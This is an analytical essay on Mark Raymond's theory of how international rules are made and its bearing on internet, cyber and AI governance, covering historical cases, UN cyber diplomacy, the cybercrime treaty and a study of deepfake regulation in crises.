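# Mark Raymond on rule-making and the global governance of AI

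## Raymond's theory of how international rules are made

Global governance is how countries with no common government make and maintain rules among themselves. They do this through treaties, UN committees, technical standards bodies and informal clubs of states. Governments, companies and campaigners now want such rules for artificial intelligence, but they disagree about who should write them and where. Mark Raymond, an international relations scholar, studies the more general question of how international actors come to make or change rules.

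Raymond directs the Cyber Governance and Policy Center at the University of Oklahoma, according to his university profile. Most of his work concerns the internet and cybersecurity. His CV of late 2025 lists little on AI: a keynote talk in Geneva in 2023, some conference papers on the regulation of digital technology, and a co-authored study of deepfake law. Any account of what his work implies for AI therefore has to start with the general theory he set out in *Social Practices of Rule-Making in World Politics* (2019).

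The book belongs to constructivism, the school of international relations which holds that shared ideas and rules shape what states want as well as what they do. Constructivists had already described many ways international norms change, such as states persuading each other, shaming each other, or adapting a foreign norm to local custom. The political scientist Miles Evers (2021), in *Review Essay 56*, recalls asking a colleague how rules, norms, practices and habits relate to one another, and the colleague laughing and saying that nobody knew. Raymond asks a narrower question, which is how a diplomat knows which way of changing a norm to use in a particular setting, and why some attempts work where others fail.

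### Primary and secondary rules

Raymond's theory starts from legal philosophy. In *The Concept of Law*, H.L.A. Hart distinguished two kinds of rule. Primary rules require, permit or forbid conduct. Secondary rules govern how people make, change, interpret and apply primary rules. Evers gives a treaty as an example of each. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons contains primary rules, since it forbids the states that join it from possessing or using such weapons. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains secondary rules, which set out who can sign a treaty on a government's behalf, how to read an unclear clause and when a state may withdraw.

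Many secondary rules are more mundane than that. In *Confronting the Ubiquity of Norms in Cyberspace and Cyber Governance*, Raymond (2020) mentions terms of reference, membership rules and voting rules as procedures that governments use to advance their interests. Raymond argues that secondary rules exist in international law, although Hart thought it largely lacked them because it had no legislature and no courts with compulsory jurisdiction. On Evers's reading, these rules serve as a competent diplomat's background knowledge of how to change a rule.

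Raymond calls the recognised ways of making and interpreting international rules "practices of rule-making". Submitting a draft resolution would be one example, and arguing that an old treaty already covers a new weapon would be another.

In Raymond's causal account, a government that wants to change a rule must choose a form for its proposal and reasons to support it before saying anything in public. It uses its understanding of the secondary rules to work out which forms and reasons other governments will recognise. When it makes the proposal, the others judge both its substance and the government's performance in making it, including whether it went to the right body and consulted the parties with a right to be heard. As Evers summarises the argument, a performance that follows the shared secondary rules is judged more favourably than one that breaks them, and so has a better chance of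 changing the primary rule.

In Raymond's theory, a well-made proposal has only a better chance of success, and it can still fail because too many states dislike it. In a talk at the Balsillie School, *Social Practices of Rule-Making for International Law in the Cyber Domain* (2020), Raymond described rule-making practices as both politically contested and rule-governed. He also holds that secondary rules shape how actors present proposals as well as how others evaluate them. A government that expects a procedural objection may recast or drop its proposal before anyone else sees it, so a historian looking only at recorded disputes would miss this effect on presentation.

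### Talleyrand at the Congress of Vienna

The book's clearest example comes from the end of the Napoleonic wars. Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia had defeated France, and the peace treaty signed at Paris in May 1814 provided for a general congress in Vienna, with delegates from all the powers on either side of the war. The four victors meant to settle the important questions among themselves, above all the future of Poland and Saxony, and present the results to everyone else. France would attend, but the victors did not intend to give it much say.

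The French negotiator, Prince Talleyrand, represented a defeated country with no allies, but he could appeal to the text of the treaty. When the four invited him to a preliminary meeting at the end of September, he objected to their calling themselves "allies", since the war was over and they no longer had a common enemy. He also argued that the treaty had given these decisions to the congress, so nothing the four agreed beforehand could have any standing. They had signed the treaty, and could hardly ignore its procedure while asking the rest of Europe to respect its terms. They put off the formal opening and widened the steering group to the eight states that had signed at Paris. In January 1815 they admitted France to the inner committee as its fifth member.

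Evers reports Raymond's conclusion that Talleyrand exploited the procedural rule calling for a congress of all the parties to force the other powers to give a defeated France equal status. The case fits the theory closely because Talleyrand made a claim in a form the other powers recognised, they judged it by a rule they had accepted, and France, though weak, got more than its armies could have won.

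But the timing of France's admission to the inner committee suggests a less flattering account of Talleyrand's success. Early in January 1815 Britain and Austria, alarmed by what Russia wanted in Poland and Prussia in Saxony, signed a secret defensive alliance with France, which joined the committee within days. On this account, procedure won Talleyrand a hearing and a useful delay, but France got the seat because two great powers wanted French troops on their side. The full congress never sat as a deliberating body, and once Talleyrand was on the committee, he stopped pressing the case of the smaller states he had left outside it.

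French equality was also fragile. Napoleon's return and defeat at Waterloo left France with a foreign military occupation and heavy reparations, according to History Today's *What was the Congress of Vienna?* The four victors renewed their alliance without France in November 1815 and brought it back into their councils only in 1818. So Evers overstates slightly in writing that the victors also had to treat France as an equal in later deliberations.

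Raymond's chapter runs to 1822 and concerns great power management, the arrangement by which the strongest states jointly take charge of keeping order. The earlier European system had relied on two opposing alliances. After 1815, according to History Today, the victors tried to form a single bloc that met in regular conferences. Raymond argues that secondary rules help explain how this happened. A rival account, *The Settlement of 1815*, gives the leading part to Britain, which used institutions to manage relations among the great powers. But it also reports that Britain proposed a general security guarantee, which failed mainly because the states involved could not make binding commitments. So the leading state did not simply get the order it wanted, though the reason had little to do with procedure.

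### The other three cases

Raymond took all four of his cases from international security, partly because it is a hard test for his theory. According to Evers, the usual view in that field is that governments put material national interests well ahead of procedural niceties. If secondary rules affect outcomes even there, they ought to matter more on simpler and less contentious issues, as Raymond said in his Balsillie School talk.

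The second case is the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which most of the world's states renounced war. Aristide Briand, the French foreign minister, first proposed that France and the United States promise never to fight each other, and Frank Kellogg, the American secretary of state, replied with an offer to open the promise to other countries. Evers is convinced by Raymond's argument that neither side had set out to produce a near-universal treaty. Secondary rules that favoured multilateral law-making turned the two-party pact into one, with exceptions for self-defence and collective security. Kellogg also had an ordinary motive for changing the proposal, since a pact with France alone looked too much like an alliance. But the procedural account helps explain why Briand could hardly turn down a treaty open to all, which Kellogg's motive does not.

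Al-Qaeda is the oddest of the four cases. In *Social Practices of Rule-Making and the Global War on Terror*, Raymond examines the public exchanges between al-Qaeda and the United States from 1996 to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Each side criticised the other's way of making and applying rules and defended its own, even though both knew that the conflict would go ahead regardless and that they disagreed deeply about what made rule-making legitimate. Appealing to sympathisers explains part of this, but abstruse arguments about procedure do not usually rouse supporters. Raymond instead argues that participants on both sides had internalised the practice of arguing about rules by arguing about procedure.

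The last case is a UN success. From 2004 the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and security ran a series of Groups of Governmental Experts. According to ENSURED, a research project on global governance, these groups became the main channel for talks between states on rules for cyberspace. In 2013 the participating states agreed that existing international law applies to the military use of information technology. The agreement is surprising because relations between Russia and the United States were getting worse at the time. Raymond argues that the diplomats were engaged in a familiar practice, applying old rules to new cases, and that the procedural rules of this practice help explain the existence, timing and form of the agreement. A further report followed in 2015.

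The claim about timing is the hardest of these to accept. Expert groups working under much the same procedure failed to agree on a report in 2005 and 2017, so the procedure cannot by itself explain why states agreed in one year and not in another. The claim about the agreement's form is easier to accept. Russia had long wanted a new treaty, but the states extended existing law instead, as one would expect if that was their practice.

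Later events give the theory some support. The process split in 2018, when the committee approved two competing proposals, creating two parallel forums. But a successor working group open to all UN members finished in July 2025 with a final report that states adopted by consensus, as UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) records. States also agreed by consensus on a permanent body to follow it. EU Cyber Direct, in *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*, considers this agreement an achievement in itself at a time when multilateral processes have more often broken up.

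Comparing al-Qaeda with the UN talks shows that actors argue about procedure whether or not they agree on the secondary rules, but that their arguments change outcomes only when they agree on those rules. This is probably the book's most useful finding for anyone who wants to apply its theory to a new field, because they can check for that agreement before expecting the theory to work.

The hard cases may not have tested the theory very hard. The Kellogg-Briand Pact had no means of enforcement and the 2013 report was not binding, so a powerful state gave up rather little by accepting either. In three of the four cases, the participants ended up with a new rule or a new application of an old one. The only real failure is al-Qaeda, where the two sides shared almost no procedure to begin with. A tougher test would have included failures among states that did share one, such as the failure of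 the 2017 expert group.

### Procedural skill and material power

Evers thinks the book changes how one should think about power in international security. Scholars in that field mostly count material resources. Raymond adds skill with procedure, which Evers treats as a source of institutional power, meaning control over others through an institution's rules. A weak state with a good negotiator can sometimes use those rules against stronger ones, and a strong state that lacks this skill may fail to get its way. In his 2020 article, written for an American audience after he had advised a congressional commission on cyber strategy, Raymond warned that no single actor, "however powerful", can shape cybersecurity norms on its own. The United States would have to persuade allies, emerging economies, companies and civil society groups, all with different ideas of what makes an argument convincing.

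The much simpler explanation of international rules given by realists such as John Mearsheimer is too crude to explain every outcome. They hold that strong states get the rules they want and that institutions reflect the distribution of power. But in November 2019 the UN General Assembly's Third Committee, on which every member state sits, approved a Russian-backed resolution to begin work on a cybercrime treaty, over the opposition of the United States. The full Assembly adopted it in late December. Under the Assembly's secondary rule of one vote per state, American military and economic strength did not prevail.

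Raymond and Justin Sherman, a technology policy specialist, discussed the committee's vote in *The U.N. passed a Russia-backed cybercrime resolution* and concluded that authoritarian governments can master rule-making as well as democracies can. The theory doesn't tie procedural skill to liberal values or to weakness. Unlike Talleyrand, Russia was not negotiating from a weak position. A large state with a capable foreign ministry can have both kinds of power, and presumably it often will, since training diplomats and staffing every committee costs money.

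A realist could also argue that strong states wrote the secondary rules. Raymond lends this some support when he observes that Western democracies have dominated rule-making procedures since 1945. If so, a weak state that follows the procedure is still working within rules that stronger states chose. The best reply is that states lose control of the procedures they write. The victors of 1814 drafted the clause that Talleyrand used against them, and the United States helped to design the Assembly in which it lost the cybercrime vote. That reply holds only as long as strong states would rather accept an unwelcome result than walk away, and Raymond says less in the book about when they walk away.

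Together, the cases suggest that material power limits how far a rule can go against the interests of the strong. Within those limits, procedure determines a good deal, including who takes part in the negotiations and whether a pact has two parties or sixty. This claim is more modest than the one the Talleyrand story suggests on its own, but the evidence supports it better.

### What the reviewers made of it

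Scholars received the book well. Martha Finnemore, a leading constructivist, wrote in an endorsement that it shows there are generic rules for making rules "that apply across contexts". Stephen Pampinella (2019) reviewed *Social Practices of Rule-Making in World Politics* for *Perspectives on Politics*. Practice theory studies world politics through what practitioners habitually do, and Pampinella credited Raymond with extending it from particular activities such as diplomacy to argument in general.

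Evers, in the more searching review, calls the book "a fantastic achievement". He values it most for turning "background knowledge", a notion he had found vague, into something researchers can look for. He also raises the serious objection that Raymond does not explain how secondary rules themselves change. The book shows how secondary rules shape disputes over primary rules, but states also fight over sovereignty, multilateralism and international law, which are secondary rules or close to it. Evers asks how these fights start, how the participants know how to conduct them, and why some succeed.

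Changes to secondary rules may be easy to explain in orderly times, because these rules can govern their own revision. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, for example, is itself a treaty, which states negotiated and ratified in the usual way. But when the parties no longer agree on the usual way, they have no shared standard for judging a proposed new one, and the book finds that procedural argument then loses its effect. Raymond's first case, great power management, seems to include the kind of change his theory leaves unexplained, since an arrangement that lets a few strong states decide for the rest looks very much like a secondary rule.

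Evers also objects that all four cases come from the modern era of sovereign states, though Raymond says in passing that secondary rules were very different in the age of city-states. A comparison across eras would show whether different secondary rules produce different practices. Without one, four modern cases cannot justify Finnemore's word "generic". Raymond also promises to say when actors will contest a norm, adapt it to local custom or reject it outright. Evers thinks the book "under delivers" on this promise because Raymond never connects particular secondary rules to these processes.

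Raymond's CV lists no published reply to either reviewer. His later work comes closer to the missing subject, notably *Authoritarian multilateralism in the global cyber regime complex* (Raymond and Sherman, 2023), which studies a diplomatic practice as it changes.

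## Lessons from internet and cyber governance

In the successful cases in Raymond's 2019 book, the governments involved shared most of their secondary rules. The internet is a harder setting because engineers, companies and governments all make rules for it and disagree about the proper way to do so.

### Many bodies, one network

No single body runs the internet. In 2014, the political scientist Joseph Nye described its governance as part of a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that together govern one field, and Raymond adopted the term. In *Multistakeholderism* (2015), Raymond and Laura DeNardis, a scholar of internet governance, listed 43 tasks in six areas that keep the internet running and named the body mainly responsible for each task.

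| Area | Example of a task | Who mainly did it in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Names and numbers | Approving new top-level domains, such as .wine | Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) |
| Technical standards | Designing the core internet protocols | Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) |
| Access and interconnection | Agreeing to exchange traffic between networks | Private network operators |
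| Cybersecurity | Responding to security problems | Computer emergency response teams |
| Online intermediaries | Handling government requests to remove content | Search engines and social media companies |
| Intellectual property | Removing material that infringes copyright | Companies that host content |

As the internet spread into everyday life, armed forces, competition authorities, trade bodies and human rights bodies also began making decisions that affected it, often for reasons that had little to do with it. In an interview with the Center for Democracy and Technology, Raymond added local governments and individual judges to the list. He said that decisions in one jurisdiction often have unintended bad effects in others.

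In 2008, for example, Pakistan ordered its internet providers to block YouTube, and the national telecoms company did so by announcing a false route to YouTube's addresses. The route leaked to networks abroad, and for a couple of hours much of the world's YouTube traffic failed to reach the site. In *Managing Decentralized Cyber Governance*, Raymond (2016) cites this outage alongside American seizures of domain names and the European "right to be forgotten". In each case a government pursued a domestic aim through infrastructure it shared with everyone else.

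### The responsibility to troubleshoot

Raymond's remedy is a new norm, the "responsibility to troubleshoot". It would oblige states, international organisations, technology firms, large commercial users of the internet and relevant civil society groups to help in good faith to fix threats to the internet's stability or to its networks' ability to work together. They would owe this duty to users everywhere, so a state would have to help foreigners on the same terms as its own citizens.

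To justify a duty this wide, Raymond describes the internet as a set of nested clubs. Every user belongs to the club of all internet users and to smaller clubs made up of the users in one country or the customers of one provider. The duty could rest on reciprocity, with each club refraining from disruption because the others promise the same, or on common membership of the largest club. Raymond thinks the two grounds are compatible but expects reciprocity to persuade more people, since few feel much loyalty to internet users as a whole.

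The name echoes the "responsibility to protect", the doctrine that states must protect their people from genocide and similar crimes, and that other states should act if a state fails to do so. But that doctrine starts from a state's duty to its own citizens and can lead to the use of force, while troubleshooting would require and authorise only peaceful cooperation.

Most of the practical work would go to computer emergency response teams, the specialists who already deal with attacks and failures. The operator of a network in trouble would notify a global clearinghouse, which would connect it with a verified team willing to help. Helpers would have to protect any private data they came across. Everyone would start by presuming that the disruption was an accident, which would make retaliation less likely. The presumption would also make it harder for a guilty government to refuse to help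 with repairs, because refusing would give others grounds to suspect that the disruption was deliberate.

Raymond assumes that governance will stay decentralised for the foreseeable future, because the actors are so varied and the subject is so complex, and he does not compare this scheme with a central internet authority. He does consider one alternative, a global ban on harmful conduct, probably by treaty. He supports efforts towards a ban but thinks it would be hard to agree on and insufficient by itself.

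Bans tend to succeed when people find the conduct disgusting, and few people feel that way about the theft of trade secrets. Some governments may think it honourable to steal secrets to help national firms, and security agencies want to keep their own hacking tools. A treaty would directly bind only states, but private companies own most of the infrastructure. If nobody could enforce the ban, violators could argue that nobody really believed in it. A ban would also not be enough "even in a world of angels", because it cannot prevent mistakes like Pakistan's.

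The argument from mistakes is hard to answer, but some of Raymond's other arguments also count against troubleshooting. He doubts that a ban can work when it is so hard to tell who did what, but a duty to help stop an attack is also of little use against a culprit nobody can identify. His scheme does have the advantage that a third party can help the victim in the meantime. He acknowledges that the response teams' global forum had few members in Africa or the Middle East when he wrote, and that someone would have to pay for the work. The "Heartbleed" flaw in widely used encryption software went unnoticed partly because the software's maintainers had too little money.

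Governments have taken some steps in this direction. In 2015 the UN's expert group on cybersecurity proposed that states should answer appropriate requests for help when malicious acts hit another state's critical infrastructure. Raymond welcomed this but pointed out that it left out accidents, most firms and ordinary users. In 2024 the UN opened a directory of national contact points for cyber incidents. The directory resembles part of the clearinghouse Raymond proposed, but it is only for states.

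A decentralised field needs a procedure for repairing failures, agreed before they occur, as well as a list of forbidden acts. Raymond would put this procedure in non-binding instruments at first, because they are easier to negotiate and revise than treaties, and firms can join them.

### What counts as multistakeholder governance

If firms and civil society groups are given duties, they will expect to help write them. People in internet governance call this power-sharing "multistakeholder", but by 2015 they were using the word for very different arrangements. Raymond and DeNardis define multistakeholder governance as "two or more classes of actors engaged in a common governance enterprise". The actors must regard the issues as public, and secondary rules (called procedural rules in the article) must divide authority among them.

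Their typology sorts arrangements by who takes part and how they divide authority. The four classes of actor are states, intergovernmental organisations such as the UN, firms, and civil society. At least two classes must take part, which allows eleven combinations: six pairs, four groups of three and one group of all four.

The article considers four forms of authority and keeps two, both of them polyarchies, in which several actors hold authority. In a heterogeneous polyarchy the actors hold different powers, like the branches of a government, while in a homogeneous one they hold similar powers, like citizens with one vote each. The article excludes pure hierarchy because one class commands and the rest obey, so the rest are not really governing. It excludes anarchy, in which nobody has authority, because actors who share a governance task must already accept some rules about how to carry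 it out. Eleven combinations and two kinds of authority give 22 possible types.

ICANN, which manages domain names and internet addresses, is a heterogeneous polyarchy of all four classes. Its parts have different formal powers. For example, when its committee of governments gives formal advice, the board must follow it or explain in writing why not. No other part of ICANN had this right in 2015. The IETF is a homogeneous polyarchy of states, firms and civil society. Anyone can join its mailing lists, and it decides without formal votes by "rough consensus and running code", meaning broad agreement on something that works. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, does not meet the test because only member states can change its treaties, although companies can pay to join its study groups.

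The IETF fits the typology awkwardly because its participants attend as individuals. Raymond and DeNardis include it because most of them work for companies, governments or universities. The IETF also shows a limit of the typology, which records only formal powers. Taking part requires technical expertise, good English and money for travel, so a ministry in a poor country may find the IETF harder to influence than a UN agency where it has a vote, although the IETF's participants are formally equal. The article describes these barriers but leaves them out of its table of types.

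Raymond does not treat multistakeholder governance as good in itself. An earlier paper by DeNardis and Raymond objected to making it the goal of internet governance. Established companies can use the label to keep newcomers out, and governments can use it to gain power over matters they did not previously control. The label is also often inaccurate, since many important tasks are closer to industry self-regulation. In 2005, a UN working group wrote a standard definition of internet governance that gave roles to governments, business and civil society, but the group itself consisted mostly of senior officials and included no representatives of the bodies that ran the internet.

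The article advises starting from the task and then choosing the form of governance. Some tasks may suit companies, others national governments or treaties, and others a mixture. This is sensible but incomplete, because the article offers no method for matching tasks to forms and says that the necessary theory may not exist yet. Its other advice is easier to apply. Anyone who wants to change who holds power in an institution has to change its rules on membership, voting and decision-making, because inviting more people to speak does not change who holds power.

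### Authoritarian multilateralism at the UN

Raymond and DeNardis also identify at least five competing views of how to make internet rules properly. Rich democracies favour treaties combined with consultation of companies and other interested groups. China and Russia favour strong sovereignty and privileges for great powers, with little or no consultation. Many former colonies also want strong sovereignty, but exercised through existing UN bodies where each state has one vote. Engineers prefer open, voluntary procedures, and companies prefer contracts and board decisions. The article advises these groups to find a working compromise on procedure before trying to settle anything else.

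States have often fought over procedure at the UN. Raymond and Justin Sherman see in this a pattern they call authoritarian multilateralism, which their 2019 article defines as the use of ostensibly liberal-democratic multilateral institutions to advance illiberal aims. They think Russia and China have become much better at multilateral diplomacy, which scholars had generally assumed favoured liberal democracies.

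Russia asked the UN for rules on "information weapons" in 1998. The United States and its allies refused to discuss a treaty, partly because they feared it would license censorship. Sukumar, Broeders and Kello (2024) write in *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime* that the United States also wanted to protect its freedom to operate in cyberspace. The compromise was the series of UN expert groups on cybersecurity that Raymond studied in his book. Russia and China later complained that these groups were too closed, and won support for a rival working group open to all UN members. Song and Pehamberger (2026) regard this as part of a successful Russian effort to weaken the legitimacy of exclusive groups within the UN.

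The complaint worked because it was largely true that most states had no seat in the expert groups, and democracies find it hard to oppose openness. The result was not clearly authoritarian, since more governments could now speak, including many democracies. But Russia and China's aims for the forum were illiberal, and so was their choice of whom to exclude. Sherman (2023), in *Chinese and Russian Efforts to Undermine the Global Internet*, explains that Beijing wants governments to drive decisions, without giving companies, academics and civil society a voice alongside them. Daniëlle Flonk and Maria Debre found the same tendency across several case studies, which are summarised in the Hitotsubashi Institute for Advanced Study's *Hollow Multilateralism* (2026). They argue that autocracies use liberal language to empty existing norms of their content, and that their procedural demands help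 to exclude non-state actors.

### The cybercrime treaty

The other main piece of evidence is the Russian-backed cybercrime treaty. In 2019, a committee voted 88 to 58, with 34 abstentions, to begin the process. China, Iran, Syria and Venezuela were among the sponsors. Raymond and Sherman thought the proposal's real purpose was to help governments cooperate in repressing dissent. They also saw that if democracies joined the drafting, they would lend support to a process they had opposed, but if they stayed away, Russia and China could write the terms.

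The democracies joined, and negotiators agreed on a text in August 2024. That October, Raymond and Sherman published an article in Binding Hook whose title called the treaty "a warning for the future of the internet". The General Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote on 24 December 2024, with the United States joining the consensus. More than sixty states signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, and it enters into force ninety days after the fortieth ratification. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, still opposes it. The think tank accepts that Washington cannot undo the treaty's passage but warns that authoritarian governments could use it to demand American help in suppressing dissent (FDD, 2025).

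The negotiations are stronger evidence for Raymond and Sherman's account of how the process began than for an authoritarian victory. Russia got a UN treaty despite American opposition, which was a procedural success. But once democracies joined the negotiations, they could use the same rules. In the last session, Iran forced votes on removing human rights safeguards from the draft and lost. The protection those safeguards provide will depend on whether courts and prosecutors use them to refuse abusive requests.

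### Why other states preferred the UN

If the 34 states that abstained in 2019 had all voted against the resolution, it would have failed by four votes. Raymond and Sherman call such countries an important "swing vote", but make them sound more passive than they were by describing them as undecided, trying to blend two models of the internet, or lacking the means to judge complex policies.

Raymond and DeNardis had given a better explanation four years earlier. Many former colonies value sovereignty because they gained it recently and with difficulty. They have few experts, so they prefer UN bodies they already know to new arrangements they would have to learn. The existing cybercrime treaty, the Budapest Convention, did not much appeal to some of them. By 2016 only 47 countries had ratified it, most of them rich democracies. A government that had no part in writing a treaty might reasonably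 want one it could help write. Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance had also damaged Washington's standing as a defender of the open internet.

Sukumar and colleagues add that states such as India, Indonesia and South Africa can gain strategically by supporting different sides on different issues and playing the great powers off against each other. When the Assembly approved both a new expert group and the open working group, many members may have just wanted to avoid offending either camp. Many also wanted binding rules for their own reasons. The Strategist's *Australia and partners need a new and imaginative agenda for UN cyber* reports that many countries in the Global South joined Russia and China in pressing for a binding cyber treaty. In a series of papers for the Carnegie Endowment, Buchan and Devanny examine how such "middle ground" states make their own cyber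 strategy, instead of treating them only as targets for influence.

Even strong critics of government control accept part of this case. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Defending Democratic Norms in Global Tech Governance* warns that a shift towards joint control by governments could threaten privacy and the internet's decentralised structure, but it also calls the frustrations of less powerful states legitimate.

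The UN record suggests that a small club that makes rules for everyone will eventually face a rival that is open to all. The club's founders can reduce the risk by giving outsiders a real role early on and paying for them to attend. Democracies that want to keep companies and civil society involved will also have to persuade undecided states at the UN. Raymond would use more than procedure to protect the wider rules-based order. In *Foreign Affairs* in November 2025, he and Moritz Graefrath argued that nuclear weapons for three American allies would strengthen it.

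## What Raymond has said and published about AI

Raymond has written far less about AI than about the internet, and his views on it are harder to establish.

### The Geneva talk

On 4 December 2023, Raymond spoke about AI governance at the Geneva Graduate Institute with Roxana Radu, who teaches digital technology policy at Oxford. The event, "Beyond Code: The Battle for Influence in AI's Global Rulebook", was the public part of a conference on the role of civil society in AI governance. The United States Mission in Geneva supported the conference.

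The two speakers asked who was leading the race to shape global AI standards and what that meant for global governance. The organisers' account of the day, the Geneva Graduate Institute's *Decoding AI Governance* (2023), covers their discussion in one sentence and does not include their answers.

The announcement of the talk, the Geneva Graduate Institute's *Beyond Code*, makes a much stronger claim, calling AI governance "a radically different evolution" from the multistakeholder governance of the internet because the people involved have conflicting interests, use different standards and prefer talking about ethics to governing. The organisers wrote the announcement, so it is not evidence of Raymond's opinion. His work with DeNardis on internet governance gives some reason to doubt the claim. They found conflicting interests and rival ideas of procedure there too, along with a lot of industry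 self-regulation under a multistakeholder label. They were not writing about AI, but if they were right, these features do not set AI governance apart.

Other sessions that day considered whether civil society groups had ever had a real say over the internet, and whether lessons from it apply to AI. *Beyond code the battle for influence in AI Global Rulebook* (Sadilova, Long and colleagues, 2024) is a student report with almost the same title as the talk, but Raymond did not write it. It examines the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention. Civil society groups had formal ways to take part in both, but technical, financial and institutional barriers limited what they could do. Internet standards bodies have much the same problem.

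### Regulatory statecraft

Two days after the Geneva talk, Raymond spoke at ETH Zurich about "regulatory statecraft", the use of technology regulation as a tool of great-power competition. He had been developing the idea with Jen Spindel, another international relations scholar, and they presented versions of a paper on it at conferences in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

The short report of the University of Oklahoma's Cyber Governance and Policy Center for the academic year 2021–2022 describes the project behind the paper. The project was meant to catalogue great powers' efforts to shape the regulation of digital technologies in domestic law, global bodies and private processes, explain why some powers use them more than others, and examine what they mean for the rule-based global order. It was to be the subject of an application to the US National Science Foundation, which Raymond's CV still listed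 as in preparation in late 2025.

The project's description covers digital technologies but does not mention AI, so applying it to AI is an inference. The inference seems reasonable because the project deals with something that Raymond's 2019 book mostly leaves out. The book follows governments that want other governments to accept a new rule. Regulators of a large market can often skip that step by setting rules at home and letting foreign companies adjust. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers companies elsewhere that serve the European market. A government that loses a vote at the UN may still get much of what it wanted by regulating its own market.

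Statecraft is hard to distinguish from ordinary regulation. European legislators may have wanted to protect consumers, weaken American companies, or both, and the text of the law would look much the same. Without independent evidence of motive, researchers could describe almost any rule made by a great power as a move against its rivals.

Raymond's institutional ties to AI have grown faster than his writing about it. The web page of his centre, the University of Oklahoma's *Cyber Governance and Policy Center*, now describes a Center for the Study of Emerging Technologies, which he co-directs and which includes AI among its subjects. DeLozier (2024) reported in *University of Oklahoma Launches Center with Artificial Intelligence, Human Creativity Focus* that he was also one of twenty researchers in a planned centre on AI and human creativity. The National Endowment for the Humanities had promised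 that centre nearly $500,000 but, according to OU Daily, ended the funding the following April. Raymond's CV still lists the grant.

### The deepfake study

Raymond's one substantial publication on AI is about deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated or altered images, recordings or videos. *Governing Harms from Deepfakes in Crisis Situations* (Tsetsura, Murtuza and colleagues, 2025) examines whether governments had prepared for the use of deepfakes in natural disasters and in conflicts between states. The lead author, Katerina Tsetsura, is a professor of public relations. Raymond is the third of four authors, and the article does not identify who wrote which part.

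Most research on deepfakes deals with fraud, elections or sexual images, but the paper covers other dangers. During a hurricane, a fake message from the emergency services could send people into the storm's path or keep them from getting help. A false missile alert, or a fake video of a president declaring war, could start a conflict or make one worse.

They use the Social Amplification of Risk Framework, which comes from research on how people respond to hazards. It describes a loop in which news of a danger changes as people pass it on, the altered version changes what they believe and do, and their behaviour prompts more messages. On this view, a deepfake does harm through the reactions it sets off, so a government that only tries to remove the video may act too late.

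The authors collected 32 documents, totalling more than 1,200 pages, in October and November 2024. The documents came from the G7 countries, the EU, the UN, the Council of Europe and the G7 itself, and included laws in force, unpassed bills, voluntary codes and policy papers. To find relevant passages, the authors searched for words such as "deepfake" and "AI-generated" and gave ChatGPT prompts drawn from their research questions. They checked the results by hand and copied every quotation from the original documents. Two researchers then divided the documents between them and grouped the passages into themes. To check each other's work, both analysed the same five documents separately, and later they went through another 17 together.

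### What the laws shared and where they differed

Disclosure was the most common of five recurring themes. The AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are fake, and requires AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can detect. Japan's guidelines recommend that businesses use watermarks or similar techniques.

Many of the documents also make platforms responsible for harmful content. The EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act do this, and a Canadian bill would have made platforms block sexual images of children and intimate images published without consent. A third theme is using existing privacy and consumer law, such as the EU's data protection regulation, against deepfakes.

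The other two themes were exemptions. Several documents protect satire, art and other kinds of free expression. A German bill, for instance, exempts uses in journalism, science and teaching. Some documents also exempt police work or national security, which worried the authors because an intelligence service might well want deepfakes for the purposes they feared, such as making a disaster worse or provoking a war.

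The jurisdictions differed much more in what they were trying to protect and in who would enforce the rules.

| Jurisdiction | Main concern | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Transparency and the risks created by platforms | National regulators, with coordination at EU level |
| United States | Separate laws on security, elections, sexual images and consumer deception | Depends on the law; in Mississippi, courts can order removal |
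| France | Use of a person's image or voice without consent | Criminal courts, and officials who can block sites for up to three months |
| Germany (bill) | Reputation and personal rights | Criminal courts |
| United Kingdom | Psychological harm, especially from sexual deepfakes | Ofcom, the communications regulator |
| Canada (bill) | Sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images | Platforms |
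| Japan | Proof of where content came from | Businesses, under guidelines without consistent enforcement |

Italy relied on general privacy law, and it was unclear how far that law covered deepfakes at all.

### The missing crisis plan

The study's main finding is that almost none of this dealt with disasters or war. The only document that mentioned deepfakes meant to incite conflict was the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act, an American bill that had not passed. The clause quoted in the study would punish anyone who removed the required label from a deepfake to cause violence or provoke "violent or diplomatic conflict", if the threat was credible. It would not help anyone respond while the fake was spreading, and a foreign intelligence service would have little reason to fear an American prosecutor. The bill also exempted American officials who made deepfakes for public safety or national security.

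No document contained a plan for deepfakes in a natural disaster. Japan's guidelines came closest to recognising the wider danger. They warn that fake content could destabilise society but do not provide for a coordinated response.

Tsetsura and colleagues concluded that nobody had clear authority to act early and that no system existed for responding at home or across borders. That overstates the gap in the EU. Article 36 of the Digital Services Act, one of the laws they reviewed, allows the European Commission to order the largest platforms to act when there is a serious threat to public security or public health. The Act's preamble gives natural disasters and armed conflicts as examples.

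The article does not mention deepfakes, so a search for that word could easily miss it. The authors admit that their search method may have overlooked relevant text. Checking ChatGPT's quotations by hand protects against invented passages, but it cannot reveal text the search missed. This is a serious weakness when the main result is that something is absent. It does not undermine the narrower finding that no government had a plan made for deepfakes in a crisis.

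The authors were also disappointed by the international documents. They found nothing about crises of this kind in the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of G7 commitments on AI, or in the UN cybercrime convention. They credited the Hiroshima process and the UN's Global Digital Compact with encouraging transparency and responsible innovation, but thought neither had any means of enforcement. They said the same of the Budapest Convention, the older cybercrime treaty.

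Their conclusion calls all four instruments "non-binding and therefore not enforceable". This is wrong about the two conventions, which are treaties. The Budapest Convention already binds the states that have ratified it, and the paper's own list of documents marks it as "In Force". The UN convention will bind its parties once enough states have ratified it.

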